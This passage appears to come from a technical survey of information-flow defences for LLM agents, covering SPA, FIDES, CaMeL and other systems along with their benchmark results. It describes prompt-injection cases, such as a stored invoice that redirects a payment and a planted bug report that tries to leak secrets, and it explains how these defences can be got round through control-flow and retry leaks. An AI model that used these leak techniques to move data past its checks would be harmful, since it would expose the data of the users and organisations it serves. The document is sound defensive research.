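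The language has no arithmetic, text templates or user-defined functions, so everything a step depends on appears in the plan by name.

Each value has a confidentiality label and an integrity label. In place of DSCC's single level, the deployer gives each tool an input ceiling (C_in) and an output level (C_out), as in the two-level design described earlier. Integrity has a matching pair: I_in is the lowest integrity the tool accepts, and I_out is the integrity of the data it brings in. For a tool call with inputs x₁ to xₙ, and labels that form a single ladder, SPA computes

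C = max(C_pc, C(x₁), …, C(xₙ))

I = min(I_pc, I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

and allows the call only if C ≤ C_in and I ≥ I_in. The result then gets the labels max(C, C_out) and min(I, I_out).

The control-flow labels C_pc and I_pc ("pc" stands for program counter) record what influenced the decision to run this step. They start as the labels of the user's request. Inside a condition, they also include the labels of the values compared, and inside a loop, the labels of the collection being looped over. Anything the planner writes directly into the plan, such as a web address, takes the request's labels.

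### One plan, line by line

For the salary task, suppose the request is Public and trusted. The HTTP client accepts only Public, trusted input and returns Public, untrusted data. The file reader accepts trusted input up to Confidential and returns Confidential, trusted data. The user's screen may show anything up to Confidential, trusted or not.

| Step | Labels of the inputs | Verdict | Labels of the result |
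|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the exchange rate from a fixed address | Public, trusted | Within the HTTP client's limits | Public, untrusted |
| 2. Open the salary file by its fixed name | Public, trusted | Within the file reader's limits | Confidential, trusted |
| 3. Have the quarantined model convert the total | Confidential, untrusted | No limit to check, because this model has no tools | Confidential, untrusted |
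| 4. Show the total to the user | Confidential, untrusted | Within the screen's limits | – |

SPA accepts the plan. Small changes to it show what each part of the rule does.

If a fifth step posts the total to the website, the plan fails the check because that step's input is Confidential and the HTTP client's ceiling is Public. SPA rejects the whole plan, so even the harmless first step does not run.

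A subtler plan fetches a fixed public page only if the payroll total exceeds one million. When the request arrives, the website's operator learns that the total has passed a million. A scan of the outgoing text would miss this leak because the address contains no salary data. SPA catches it because every step inside the condition inherits the total's Confidential label.

If the agent takes the file name from the web page, the name's integrity label is "untrusted", and the file reader accepts only trusted input. Without this rule, the page could determine which file the agent opens.

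A last step that posts a fixed notice would pass the check, because neither the wording nor the decision to send it depends on the salaries. This leaves a small gap, because a failed step ends the plan, so a missing notice could reveal that the salary file wouldn't open.

SPA still sets one output level per tool, so it treats every file the file reader opens as Confidential, whatever the file contains. Knowing the order removes the false alarms that come from assuming the worst sequence, but labelling every file alike still causes errors.

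### Labels that last from one request to the next

Many agents save results for later use, and those results can contain an attack. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent for an invoice on Monday and tells it to save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The steps are the ones the user wanted, but the money would go to the attacker.

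SPA stores each result with its labels and a description, which covers the result's format and meaning and the reason for the step. The planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday, the new planner reads only the description and adds a `retrieve` step, which brings back the value with its old labels. The account number is still untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

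This partly closes a gap in DSCC, where a new session starts at Public by default. But if the user copies text from Monday's answer into Tuesday's request, the request's labels replace the text's original ones.

To test storage, Girrens and Wang split 97 benchmark tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with flow checks on and 95.4% with them off. Descriptions of stored results are therefore usually enough for the planner. Also showing it the stored values, with flow checks off, raised task completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

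With flow checks on, the benchmark recorded successful attacks in two of 949 runs (0.2%), although SPA had rejected the plan in both. The attack wasn't designed to lie dormant between requests, so this was a weak test of delayed attacks.

### The AgentDojo results

The original 97 tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking work in which attackers plant instructions in tool outputs. Girrens and Wang ran them on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, with and without flow checks. The agent planned first in both set-ups.

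| | Flow checks off | Flow checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 949 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| Baseline utility (tasks completed without an attack), as published | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| The same, counting each task once | 51 of 97 | 27 of 97 |
| Trials in which the plan ran | about 81% | about 37% |
| Trials that the flow check rejected | – | about 53% |

The published percentages weight each group of tasks by its number of attack runs, which is why they differ slightly from the task counts.

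Planning first left only four of the 949 attacks for the flow checks to stop. All four were on one banking task, where text that the quarantined model had extracted reached a powerful tool. Three caused unauthorised transfers, and one changed a password. A fixed plan cannot prevent this, because the steps are right and only the values are wrong. The flow checks stopped these four attacks, but they also prevented the agent from completing 24 of the 51 tasks it could otherwise complete. The test had no ordinary agent for comparison, so some of the other 945 attacks might have failed against GPT-5.4-nano anyway.

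The rejections came mainly from the integrity rules, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives, as an example of easy planning, an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a named text file and pays the bill in it. The amount and account number come from the file, so if its contents count as untrusted and payments need trusted input, no correct plan can pass. SPA has no way to deliberately raise a trust label after a check, which is called endorsement.

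Girrens and Wang don't report how many plans failed on confidentiality alone. An organisation that only wants to keep data classes apart would probably lose far fewer tasks than these figures suggest.

The losses also varied by task type, with 10 of 40 office tasks, 6 of 21 chat tasks, 7 of 20 travel tasks and 1 of 16 banking tasks lost. Five of the banking tasks count as completed even if the agent does nothing, so SPA may have rejected the plans for some of the 27 tasks counted as completed.

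SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, in case an attacker wrote one of them. In this mode, a separate model call first invents suitable tools from the user's request alone. The planner writes its plan with those tools, and SPA then tries to match them to the installed ones. Matching failed in about three quarters of trials, and baseline utility fell to 14.1% even without flow checks.

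### Repairing a rejected plan

Girrens and Wang allow only one attempt so that an attacker can't use feedback as a channel. This seems stricter than necessary for the flow check. The verdict depends on the plan, the tool policies and the stored labels, none of which contains tool output, so the planner could safely learn why its plan failed. A second attempt wouldn't help with the bill, but it could help when there is a safer way to get the same result.

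*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) returns failed plans to the planner. A plan is a graph of tool calls with conditions on the branches. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. For example, one airline rule requires an agent to confirm, before cancelling a booking, that none of its flights has been flown. If a plan skips that step, the planner gets a diagnosis and a limited number of further attempts. If Dafny still can't prove that the plan obeys every rule, the agent proceeds with the best plan it has, and a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

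On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke a rule, and the agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternatives. The monitor is built to guarantee that no run breaks a rule, but only for rules that people have approved. The higher completion rate is better evidence for planning, because it suggests that a checked plan helps the agent recover when the monitor blocks a call.

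Rules like the airline's are about the order of steps, which sensitivity labels can't express. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent that needs both a data-flow rule and an order rule. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. No attacker is involved. The flow rule would keep the appointment's details from anyone not attending it, and the order rule would require the agent to email every attendee after each change. Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them, but it didn't cover longer sequences. *ETAS*, a programming language for agents from Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks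 order rules in its compiler. A developer can require an approval request before any write request, and the compiler adds a run-time monitor wherever it can't check the rule in advance.

### Agent programs that must compile

An agent can write its plan in an ordinary programming language whose compiler enforces the policy, instead of in a special plan language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short programs in Scala 3. In TACIT, a capability is a value that a program must hold to perform an action such as writing to a file or contacting a server. The compiler tracks which capabilities each function uses, and nothing runs until the code compiles.

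Sensitive files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper, and the compiler accepts the function only if it uses no capabilities. The function can count words or extract a date, but it can't save, send or print anything. Its result is wrapped too. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents and the agent gets only a placeholder. The program can also pass the wrapped text to a trusted local model for a summary, and the model's answer stays wrapped, including in later turns.

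Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks and added 11 requests for the secrets, made outright or under a pretext, for a total of 131 trials per model.

| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, unwrapped | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that leaked a secret | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
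| Trials with no leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed under attack | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Sonnet's low score without the wrapper may be an artifact of the set-up, since the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Writing Scala also did little harm to performance. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. Compiler errors forced a retry for at most 7.93% of the programs in any τ²-bench test.

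TACIT adds little overhead partly because it enforces less than SPA. It keeps classified data in, but it doesn't reject an action because an untrusted web page suggested it, so an agent with permission to write to a file can still be tricked into writing the wrong thing there. The compiler also can't check outside programs that the agent starts, so an organisation that permitted `ping` would be open to the attack on Claude Code described in the opening section. A program could also leak a little information by running longer for some secrets than for others.

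When integrity is enforced as well, agents again complete fewer tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which agents write Haskell. The compiler limits the kinds of action a program may take, and a library checks the flow labels as the program runs. To simulate the worst case, the researchers made any sub-agent that read an injected instruction obey it. All 735 injections failed against each of four models with policies on, while up to 42% succeeded with policies off. But the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, for example from 523 to 351 with Claude Opus 4.7. SPA's loss was 47%, though it was tested on different models and a wider set of tasks.

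### When the agent must react to what it finds

SPA's plans can branch, but only in ways the planner foresaw. If a checkout page unexpectedly asks the agent to log in, the agent can't add a login step, so the user has to look at the result and make a new request. AgentDojo hardly tests this, since only 6 of its 97 tasks need a change of plan along the way, according to Li and colleagues, who built the AgentDyn benchmark. All 60 AgentDyn tasks need one, and there, much of the usefulness was lost by defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, which tracks individual values at run time. SPA's 29.0% is therefore probably optimistic for open-ended work.

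The compiled approaches check smaller pieces of the plan, so the agent can react to results between them. A TACIT agent runs one program, reads any output that isn't classified, and then writes the next program. In ELBA, a program can pass its results to a sub-agent, which works under the same policy or a stricter one. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's chat tasks as CaMeL but took about three times as long, mainly because it called the model repeatedly.

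*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves gaps in a program that the model fills when execution reaches them. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so a mistake in the last line prevents the first line from running. On τ²-bench, this approach solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call that "on par", which is too favourable a description of a 14-point gap. In their version of AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded across two models. The compiler can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs.

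Checking piece by piece also doesn't guarantee that the whole task is allowed. SPA runs nothing unless it accepts every step. A compiler that checks one program at a time approves the first before checking the third, so an agent might cancel a booking and then find that policy forbids the replacement.

None of these systems lets an agent read a secret and then act freely on it. A TACIT agent can have the local model summarise a confidential complaint, but the agent sees only a placeholder for the summary, so it can't use the summary to decide whether to refund the customer or email the supplier. *LACUNA* relaxes this slightly by letting a trusted local model write new code after reading the complaint, but that code can't send or save anything.

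## Tracking the sensitivity of a whole session

Run-time tracking doesn't require a plan made in advance. The agent chooses each step based on what it has just found, and the software around it records how sensitive that material is. The simplest record is one sensitivity label for the whole session, which is what DSCC's run-time half keeps.

### DSCC's runtime rules

Every file, table or page in DSCC has a data class and, optionally, a flag that prohibits sending it outside the organisation. When the agent uses a tool on such an item, DSCC looks up both in a catalogue and updates the session's record. For an item with class Cᵣ and flag φᵣ, the update is

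Cₛ ← max(Cₛ, Cᵣ)

φₛ ← max(φₛ, φᵣ)

Session tracking uses the same operators as the static half, but applies them to what the agent has opened rather than what its tools may open. Neither value can fall during the session.

The runtime half can therefore distinguish between two cases, described in the opening section, that the static half treats alike. The mark stays at Public if a file reader opens only press releases, but rises above the tool's declared level if the file reader opens a Restricted document.

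Before each tool call, DSCC checks three guards:

1. The session's flag is 1, and the tool is outbound.
2. The item that the agent wants to open has the flag, and the chain includes an outbound tool.
3. The merged policy from checkout prohibits transmission, and the tool is outbound.

If any guard fires, DSCC records which NIST control the call would have violated and revokes the session. This blocks the forbidden call and all later calls, so the agent can't continue the task.

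All three guards depend on the prohibition flag, and none checks the data class. A Confidential report without the flag raises the mark to Confidential, but no guard stops the agent from posting the report to an outside server. An organisation that relied on these guards alone would have to flag everything it wanted to keep internal.

The guards also do not stop the planning-tool breach. A fourth guard could prevent it by blocking any tool with Cᵢ < Cₛ, which would extend clearance mode into the running session.

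### Three scenarios and the static check

Schneider and colleagues demonstrate the runtime half on three scenarios:

| Agent | What it opens | Session's mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Public documents and a shareable product catalogue | Public | It runs an analysis and posts a summary to Slack |
| Data analysis | Public documents and product prices, then employee salaries | Confidential, with the flag | DSCC blocks a cloud upload and revokes the session |
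| Exfiltration | A legal memo, on its first call | Restricted, with the flag | DSCC blocks a call to an outside service and revokes the session |

In the second scenario, the salary query succeeds, and DSCC intervenes only when the agent tries to upload something. In the third, the mark reaches Restricted on the first call, so the agent never gets to use an outbound tool.

None of these three sessions could start under the published static rules. All three use tools from the 32-tool catalogue, where the only database tool is Confidential and the Slack and cloud upload tools are Public and outbound. Clearance mode rejects the first two scenarios because the tools' levels differ, and taint mode rejects them under the boundary rule. The third joins the HTTP Client to a tool that can read internal files, and every such tool in the catalogue is above Public. Choosing other tools wouldn't help,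 because neither mode permits any pair that joins a Public tool to one with a higher class.

Schneider and colleagues begin each walkthrough after checkout and don't explain how the session got its token. Perhaps they ran the runtime half separately.

The runtime half also has a smaller internal mismatch. Taken literally, the second guard should revoke the data analysis session at the salary query, because the salaries have the flag and the chain includes a cloud upload tool. The scenario makes sense only if "chain" means the tools the agent has already called.

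With both halves switched on as published, the guards have few calls to stop. A session that passes checkout contains either internal tools only, in which case there are no outbound calls, or some of the five Public tools. A guard can therefore fire only if a Public tool opens something above its declared level, as when a web-fetching tool reaches a flagged page on the company's intranet. The guards are a useful safeguard against wrong policies, but they don't allow any work that the static half forbids.

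Runtime tracking would let an agent use more tool combinations only if checkout stopped classifying each tool by the most sensitive data it might handle. A tool's class could instead limit what it may open. The session's mark would start at the class of the request, and DSCC would apply the boundary rule at each outbound call. The research agent could then finish its task. This change would admit all 161 tool pairs that taint mode now rejects, but an agent could use the outbound tool only until it opened something too sensitive to send.

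The second guard would also have to be removed. In the exchange-rate task from the previous section, it would revoke the session as soon as the agent opened a flagged salary file, even though the agent had finished using the website.

Deciding later can also make an agent lose work it has already done. Nobody knows how often this would happen in practice. Schneider and colleagues used scenarios for the runtime half because the data an agent might open is almost unlimited, so there are no runtime block rates to compare with the static ones.

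### Label creep

A single mark that only rises will eventually block harmless work. For example, if an agent opens a salary file to check one name, the session becomes Confidential, and the agent can't later post the canteen menu to a public page. This build-up of restrictions is called label creep.

A simple calculation shows how quickly it happens. Suppose a session makes m tool calls in random order and b of them open sensitive data. The first sensitive call comes, on average, at position (m + 1)/(b + 1). That call and all later ones run under the high mark, so the expected share of calls affected is

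b(m + 1) / (m(b + 1))

In a session of 20 calls, one sensitive call affects an average of 52.5% of the calls, four affect 84%, and ten affect 95.5%. Fewer calls are affected if the agent reads sensitive data last, but it often needs that data to decide what to do next.

The session's mark has to stay high after the agent has finished with the salary file, even if the secret text has gone from its context. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe the underlying problem in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. In their example, a program sets a public variable to 0 and changes it to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. If the bit is 0, the program never makes the second assignment, so a runtime monitor has nothing to check. But anyone who sees the 0 can still work out the secret. An agent could leak salary information in the same way by reading the file, clearing its context, and then either posting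 or not posting a fixed notice.

Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that label creep makes runtime labelling too restrictive for general use. They preferred to analyse a program's text in advance. This analysis can show that a later statement runs regardless of a secret's value, but it needs program text, which an ordinary agent doesn't have.

Stefan, Russo and colleagues are more optimistic about runtime labels in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. Their system, LIO, is a Haskell library. It keeps one rising label for a whole computation, much as DSCC does for a session, but it also puts a ceiling on that label. If the program tries to read something above the ceiling, it gets an error it can handle, and its label doesn't change.

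The same idea would suit agents. If an agent has to post its results to a public site, the organisation could give the session a ceiling of Public. A stray salary query would then fail, and the agent could still post its summary. DSCC also keeps the salaries inside the organisation, but it lets the query succeed and revokes the session at the upload, so the rest of the work is lost.

Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support for session labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The CLI keeps one label for the agent's context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to each later tool call. So far, it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own MCP server.

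Creep can be even faster when labels list the people who may read the data. In another version of Microsoft's email example, Priya sends a sales preview to the user, Alex, without copying Marco, who has emailed Alex separately. The permitted readers of anything based on both emails are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking. This is right if the reply might contain the sales figures. But if the agent reads private emails from ten colleagues in one session, Alex is again the only permitted reader, and the agent can't answer any of the ten by itself, even about lunch.

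### Dividing the work between agents

If each agent keeps its own label, one agent can read the salaries while another stays free to post. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this to measure how much the arrangement of agents can reduce label creep.

Each task is represented as a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output, and each call is assigned to one agent. Sensitivity labels are either low or high, and certain calls introduce the high label. An agent gets the high label if it makes such a call, or if it receives or relays material from an agent already labeled high. It then keeps the label until the task ends. The "utility loss" is the share of calls that introduce the high label or are made by an agent that already has it.

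Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. Gregory and colleagues compared each layout with an ideal one, which directly links every pair of agents that need to exchange results and has no other links. The table shows the extra loss for five tool-using agents when four of the 20 calls are sensitive. Density is the share of possible links that the layout has.

| Layout | Links | Density | Loss above the ideal |
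|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh: every agent has a link to every other | 10 | 1.00 | None |
| Ring | 5 | 0.50 | About 3 percentage points |
| Hierarchy: two managers and a supervisor relay messages | 7 | 0.25 | About 4 points |
| Star: a central orchestrator relays messages | 5 | 0.33 | About 5 points |

The orchestrator in the star is a weak point because, once it has relayed one sensitive result, it passes the high label on with every later message. In the hierarchy, agents under the same manager can communicate without involving the other branch, which is probably why it loses less than the star despite its lower density.

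Across these four layouts and five random ones, the correlation between density and utility loss was as strong as −0.96. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so −1 would mean that a denser layout always loses less. The average number of steps between two agents had a correlation of 0.87 with the loss. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on only nine layouts and the simulation's rules guarantee that relaying spreads labels, so layouts with fewer relays ought to do better.

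More agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context keeps some labels separate. But someone has to monitor the links between agents, and a mesh of five agents has 10 links, while a mesh of twenty has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparse random networks as a compromise, since linking each pair with a probability of 0.3 should need 70% fewer links than a mesh. However, the five-agent network they drew with that setting had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links. Its good result in that test is therefore weak evidence of how a sparse network would perform.

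Giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking data, lowered the loss in every layout. This is probably the most practical finding, because an organisation can apply it without adding agents or links.

The simulation uses random task graphs instead of real work and contains no language models. It also counts every call under the high label as a loss, although DSCC's guards would block only outbound calls. The percentages therefore measure how far labels spread, not how much work an agent fails to finish. Gregory and colleagues plan to test real workloads next. Even the ideal layout had substantial losses in the simulation, so they conclude that a practical system also needs declassification, the deliberate lowering of a label.

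### Labelling items instead of sessions

Label creep gets worse when an agent saves memories for later sessions. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer for agents that gives each saved item its own label. In the paper's example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). If the session had a single label, everything in it, even a preference for aisle seats, would be marked untrusted because of the web page and secret because of the email.

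AgentKernel labels the memories in five steps:

1. Divide the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. Extract the items that might be worth saving.
3. Work out which segments support each item.
4. Find the least restrictive label whose sources are still enough to support the item, within a set tolerance.
5. If several such labels exist and none is stricter than another, keep them all.

The last step covers items with more than one source. For example, a delivery date might appear in both the private email and the web page. The agent could treat the date as secret but trusted, based on the email, or as public but untrusted, based on the page.

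Zou and colleagues call session labels sound but unusable, because they never miss a restriction but apply far too many. They admit that item labels can miss restrictions. If an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between two segments, AgentKernel might attribute an item to the wrong source and give it too weak a label. They accept this risk because a separate layer limits the files and network addresses that each tool can reach. That layer would stop a tool from contacting an unapproved server, but not from sending an under-labelled secret to an approved one. They haven't yet measured how often item labels are wrong or how many useful memories the method saves.

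*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) shows how a label can stop applying, though its labels track trust rather than secrecy. For each new memory, the system estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new memory inherits the least trusted level among the entries whose influence exceeds a threshold. If everything in the context is given full influence, the result is close to a session label. A secondary language model can score influence more selectively, so that a memory isn't distrusted just because it shared a context with a web page.

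If an agent summarises a web page, later summarises the summary, and so on, the influence score can fall until the text no longer counts as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou tested a case in which the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step. By the fifth step it is about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary no longer counts as untrusted. They put the safe threshold for chains of this length at 0.10 or lower. But a lower threshold also restricts more harmless memories, which brings back some of the creep the scores were meant to avoid.

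MemLineage also treats a memory as trusted if no earlier entry exceeds the threshold. An attacker who can manipulate the scoring model into giving low scores can therefore remove the warning. Ouyang and Hou make this harder by passing the text to the scoring model strictly as data, and they note that an organisation can reverse the default if it accepts more false alarms.

Item labels mainly reduce the creep from one session to the next. An agent that needs only the seat preference can load it without the email, so the new session starts as public and trusted. If the agent loads both, the model mixes them in its context again, and anything it writes from then on may depend on the email.

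## Tracking individual values at run time

When a whole session shares one label, an agent that opens a salary file can no longer post the canteen menu. Labeling each value separately would allow the post, because the menu doesn't come from the salary file. This tracking is fairly easy in conventional programs. When a program adds x and y to get z, z takes the stricter of their labels, and unrelated variables keep their own.

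### Why a model's context mixes everything

A language model computes each word of its output from everything in its context. If the context contains both the salary file and the menu, the model may well copy only the menu, but nobody can prove that from the text, because the salaries could have affected the wording or the decision to post anything. Gregory and colleagues say that tracking data precisely through model output remains difficult, and give this as a reason to study the layout of agents instead.

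In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) cautiously give every model response the combined labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. In an ordinary agent, each tool result goes into the context, so after one sensitive result everything the model writes is labelled sensitive, and the value labels allow no more than a single label for the whole session would.

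A system can avoid this by keeping sensitive values out of the context, so that the model's output can't depend on them, but the model then has to plan without seeing the data. Alternatively, the system can let the model read everything, estimate which inputs actually influenced an output, and drop the other inputs' labels. This gives weaker guarantees because the estimates are sometimes wrong.

### FIDES: hiding values from the planner

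Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that hides values in four steps:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the planning model's context. If a field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool by name, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call.
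4. Ordinary code checks the labels of the call and of each argument against the tool's policy, and blocks the call if any label is too restrictive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails but receives only variable names. It calls a quarantined model, as in SPA, to summarise them, then passes the variable holding the summary to the Slack tool. Since the planner never read the emails, an attacker's text in them couldn't have influenced the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. The policy can require the decision and the recipient to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message. It can also require that everyone in the Slack channel be allowed to read the emails.

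When the planner needs to know what a variable contains to choose its next step, it can open the variable, which raises the context's label for the rest of the session. It can instead ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, and a policy may let such small answers through. This works well against injected instructions, because an attacker can't fit instructions into a "yes". It is riskier for secrets, because a yes-or-no answer may reveal the whole secret, such as whether the company is about to dismiss someone. Costa and colleagues didn't test this option.

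If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees that secret contents never flow directly to a place the policy forbids. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would rule out almost every publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

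### How much work hiding saves

The original tests used GPT-4o and o1, both long since replaced. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, ran FIDES on AgentDojo again with slightly newer models. They assumed that a person must approve any consequential action that the software can't show to be safe, and counted the approvals. These are the results for o3-mini:

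| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals, over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, so a person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies | 59.1% | about 17 |

Comparing FIDES with a single context label gives the best measure here of what hiding data adds, and the gain is substantial. With o4-mini, however, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals, while Prudentia needed 19.2. A planner that doesn't know the rules tends to open variables unnecessarily.

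These figures come almost entirely from rules about trust. In both studies, FIDES hid only untrusted data, and nobody measured how much work it saves when it hides Confidential data from the planner. The method should work for confidentiality too, since the algorithm treats both kinds of label alike, but the savings could be quite different.

Hiding also helps less when the right action depends on the data. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. An example is "read my emails and, if someone wants a meeting, create it".

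### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It works only in Python so far. Labels record whether content is trusted and whether it is public, private or "user identity", the level for credentials and personal data. A developer labels what each tool returns and can limit what a tool may receive.

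In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker submits a report with instructions to read a settings file containing secrets and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then marks the agent's context as private. The comment tool is allowed only when the context is public, so FIDES blocks the comment or requires a person to approve it.

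This release automatically hides only untrusted results, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to protect confidential data. The published algorithm would hide a trusted, private file, but the release puts it straight into the context, which makes the rest of the run private. An organisation's own documents therefore cause as much label creep as they would with a session label.

The other is the default for unlabelled tools. The release treats their output as untrusted and public, which Microsoft calls secure by default. Treating the output as untrusted is right, but treating it as public means that if a developer forgets to label a salary database, the confidentiality check will let a public comment tool send its contents. An organisation can change that default to "private", and probably should.

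The release also has a dry-run mode, which carries the labels along but blocks nothing. Before enforcing a policy, an organisation could use this mode to find out how much legitimate work the policy would stop.

### CaMeL: a program that carries values past the planner

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the planner further from the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a value from free text, such as a date in an email, it calls a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

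Each variable records where its value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function, on the call's actual arguments. SPA, by contrast, checks its whole plan before anything runs. In the canteen example, the salary total would keep the salary file's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter would block posting the total to a public page but still allow the menu to be posted.

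The planner can write a program that branches on a hidden value, but unlike the planner in FIDES, it can't read the value and then revise its plan. Odersky and colleagues also note that the restricted Python has no user-defined or recursive functions.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Like SPA, CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if a secret balance exceeds some threshold. But the program can pass the secret through two flags instead, using the gap in run-time checks that Sabelfeld and Myers described:

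1. Both flags start as true and public.
2. If the balance is high, the program sets the first flag to false.
3. If the first flag is still true, the program sets the second flag to false.
4. If the second flag is still true, the program sends the email.

When the balance is high, step 3 does nothing, so the second flag keeps its public label and the email goes out, revealing the secret. An outside attacker would struggle to get CaMeL's planner to write such a program, because the planner reads only the user's request. The gap matters more if the planning model may be working against the user.

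Garby and colleagues describe another leak. CaMeL lets the planner try again after a failure, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attempt can leak one bit of it. Leaking one bit is tolerable, but the retry loop doesn't track these leaks, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

They built an agent on a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that the interpreter enforces the labels for any program the agent writes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. All but 2 of their agent's 1,296 attacked runs were safe.

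CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the first agent's program can paste a tool result into the written instructions for the second. The second agent's planner then reads text that CaMeL was supposed to keep from it. The proposed fix, Multi-CaMeL, requires these values to be passed as variables, with their records of origin attached.

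### ChainCaps: a list of permitted destinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sensitivity level with a "budget", a list of what may still happen to a value. Each entry pairs an operation with a scope, such as "send by HTTP, to addresses under api.example.com" or "write a file, under /tmp/reports". Permission for a scope includes every narrower scope inside it.

Each source o has a starting budget, Init(o). When tool t turns the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, ChainCaps computes

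B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's policy allows its outputs. Before a call with arguments a, ChainCaps works out which permission the call needs, Req(t, a). It allows the call only if

Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every value x that contributed to the arguments.

In the paper's main example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Suppose the policy lets the agent display salaries but not send them, and puts no such limit on the web figures or the summarising tool:

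B(salaries) = {display}

B(web figures) = {display, send}

B(summary) = {display, send} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, send} = {display}

ChainCaps therefore shows the summary to the user and blocks the email. An intersection never adds permissions, so a value can have a permission only if every source it was derived from had that permission at the start.

### Why one scale can't express these permissions

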